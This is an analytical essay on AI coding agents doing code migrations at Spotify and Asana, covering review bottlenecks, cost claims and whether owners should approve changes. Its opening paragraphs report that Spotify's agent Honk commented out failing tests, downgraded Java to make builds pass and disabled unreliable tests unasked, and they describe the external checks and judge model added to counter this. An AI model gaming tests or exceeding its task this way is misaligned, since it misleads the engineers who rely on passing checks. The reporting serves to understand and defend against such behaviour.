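Early versions of Honk commented out failing tests or moved a program to an older version of Java to make the build pass, according to InfoQ's report on the talk, *QCon London 2026* (2026). Spotify responded by adding checks outside the agent's control. The system selects these checks based on the files in a project, according to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025). For example, if it finds a Maven project file, it runs the Maven build and tests. The agent can request a check but has no information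 about what the check involves, and no pull request opens until all the checks pass.

Spotify also had a second model compare each finished change with the original instructions. This "judge" rejected about a quarter of the agent's sessions, usually because the agent had made changes nobody asked for, such as tidying other code or disabling an unreliable test. The agent then corrected itself about half the time. Spotify had not tested the judge's accuracy. InfoQ reports that the team had removed the judge by March 2026 because it blocked valid changes and newer models needed less supervision.

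Spotify considers the most serious failure to be a pull request that passes every check but is still wrong, because such faults are hard to spot among thousands of similar changes. They are especially likely in components with few tests. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a later post in the same series, gives the example of a data team that wanted to retire two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines read directly. Honk often guessed the wrong replacement for an old field until the team listed every old field and its replacement in a table. Where the right replacement depended on how a pipeline used the data, the team had Honk leave the field unchanged and add a comment linking to instructions for the owner.

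Most of these pipelines had no tests that ran during the build, so their owners had to test the changes by hand before merging them. The team rolled out 240 pull requests and estimates that this saved ten weeks of engineering work. But it had also estimated ten weeks for migrating all 1,800 pipelines manually, and it gave up on using Honk for one of the three kinds of pipeline because those varied too much. The saving also does not appear to account for the time owners spent testing.

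Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) reports that the company had merged more than 1,500 AI-generated pull requests by November 2025. Four months later it was merging 1,000 every ten days, which had once taken three months, and review had become the bottleneck. According to InfoQ, Spotify responded by letting the engineer in charge of a migration approve that migration's pull requests, closing old pull requests, and adding an inbox that helps developers decide what to review first. It was also considering merging documentation changes automatically.

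Letting engineers approve their own migrations removes the second reviewer that Chromium still requires. This changes less at Spotify than it would elsewhere, because most of the company's simpler maintenance changes already merge without anyone reading them. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company's most recent Java migration across its backend services took three days. The faulty dependency upgrade of September 2026 shows the risk, though Spotify has not said whether anyone reviewed it.

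The company's longer-term answer is to make its programs more alike. Agents make fewer mistakes in code that follows the same conventions everywhere, and reviewers can spot anything unusual more quickly.

### Asana's two-week migration

A migration at Asana, a work management software company, needed little from other teams. The company's web developers had written thousands of tests with Enzyme, a library that had lost community support, and wanted to move to React Testing Library. *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (Asana, 2026) describes running up to four agents at a time, each in a different directory, with a five-sentence prompt. The work took a week and a half of engineering time and cost about $12,000, of which $11,000 was for the models.

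Asana contrasts this with five years and $6 million. Dan Ubilla, who leads Asana's developer productivity group, explained those numbers to Gergely in *The Pulse*. The company expected to finish in five years at its existing pace, working on the migration intermittently because it was a low priority. It had already converted about a quarter of more than 4,000 files. To estimate the cost, it took a generous figure for the time needed to convert one file by hand, multiplied it by the 3,000 or so that remained, and added some cleanup.

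Asana's figure of $6 million for 3,000 files comes to about $2,000 a file. Airbnb had estimated that converting 3,500 Enzyme files by hand would take one and a half engineer-years. At that rate, and at the $300,000 a year used in Asana's case, 3,000 files would cost about $390,000. Asana says its figure also covers better test coverage and other improvements, but the comparison suggests $6 million is far too high. Even $390,000 is more than 30 times what the models and servers cost, though their cost excludes the engineer's time.

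OpenAI, whose models Asana used, reports in its case study *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) that an engineer checked progress twice a day and reviewed every change. If one person reviewed all 3,000 files in a week and a half, or about 60 working hours, and did nothing else, each file got an average of 72 seconds.

So the review cannot have been very detailed, unless others helped. It was also difficult, because the new test cannot be a line-by-line copy of the old one. An Enzyme test works on one component and may check a number stored inside it, while a React Testing Library test checks what appears on the page. A conversion may therefore drop a check without causing a failure. Neither company mentions planting a few faults in the product and running both sets of tests, which would show whether the new tests catch as much as the old ones.

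Asana's agents were changing tests rather than the code customers use, so a mistake could let a later bug through but would not break the product immediately. Asana's main difficulties were slow tools and outdated internal documents that still recommended Enzyme.

### Should changes merge without the owner's review?

Newman and colleagues quote instructions from the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans". They also cite guidelines from the security organization OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian that require a person to review every change.

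There is a good case for not requiring owners to approve the changes in a uniform migration. If 1,000 edits follow the same pattern, the thousandth owner is unlikely to notice something that the tests and a specialist both missed. Many owners don't read such changes closely, so requiring their approval may only add delay. Google's experience with Arm supports this. The share of applications that had to return to x86 was lowest in the final phase, when owners no longer gave approval, although engineers had also fixed some bugs by then.

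Owners should be asked to review changes because they may know things the tests don't cover. For example, an owner may know that a bank reads the program's log files, or that a script with no recent runs is the only way to recover from an outage. A rollback helps only if someone notices the fault, and it does not restore data that the new version has already overwritten. But an owner's knowledge helps only if they think of it during the review, and a busy reviewer may not. The mail program's developers, for example, knew the program but still merged the fix that would have broken it.

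Suppose a migration asks owners to review all 1,000 of its pull requests, and each review takes 15 minutes, for a total of 250 hours. Four of the pull requests contain a fault that only an owner could recognize, and owners who read carefully find two of them. The owners then spend 125 hours for each fault they find. That is too long to spend preventing a misspelled log message, but it may be reasonable for payroll software.

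Suppose the central team can pick out 50 programs that handle money or write permanent records, and that these contain three of the four faults. Reviewing only those 50 takes 12.5 hours and finds one or two faults, which is about eight hours of review per fault. The changes to the other 950 can merge after the usual tests and a gradual release. This works only if the team chooses the right 50, and perhaps only a program's owner knows how important it is.

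A specific question can also get more information from an owner than a request to approve a long list of edits. Honk took this approach in its comments on ambiguous data fields. For `price-report`, the pull request could include the question: "`backfill.py` has no logged runs since March. Does anyone still need it?" If the owner says yes and explains why, an engineer can write a test that rebuilds a lost report, so the next migration won't depend on the same person being available.
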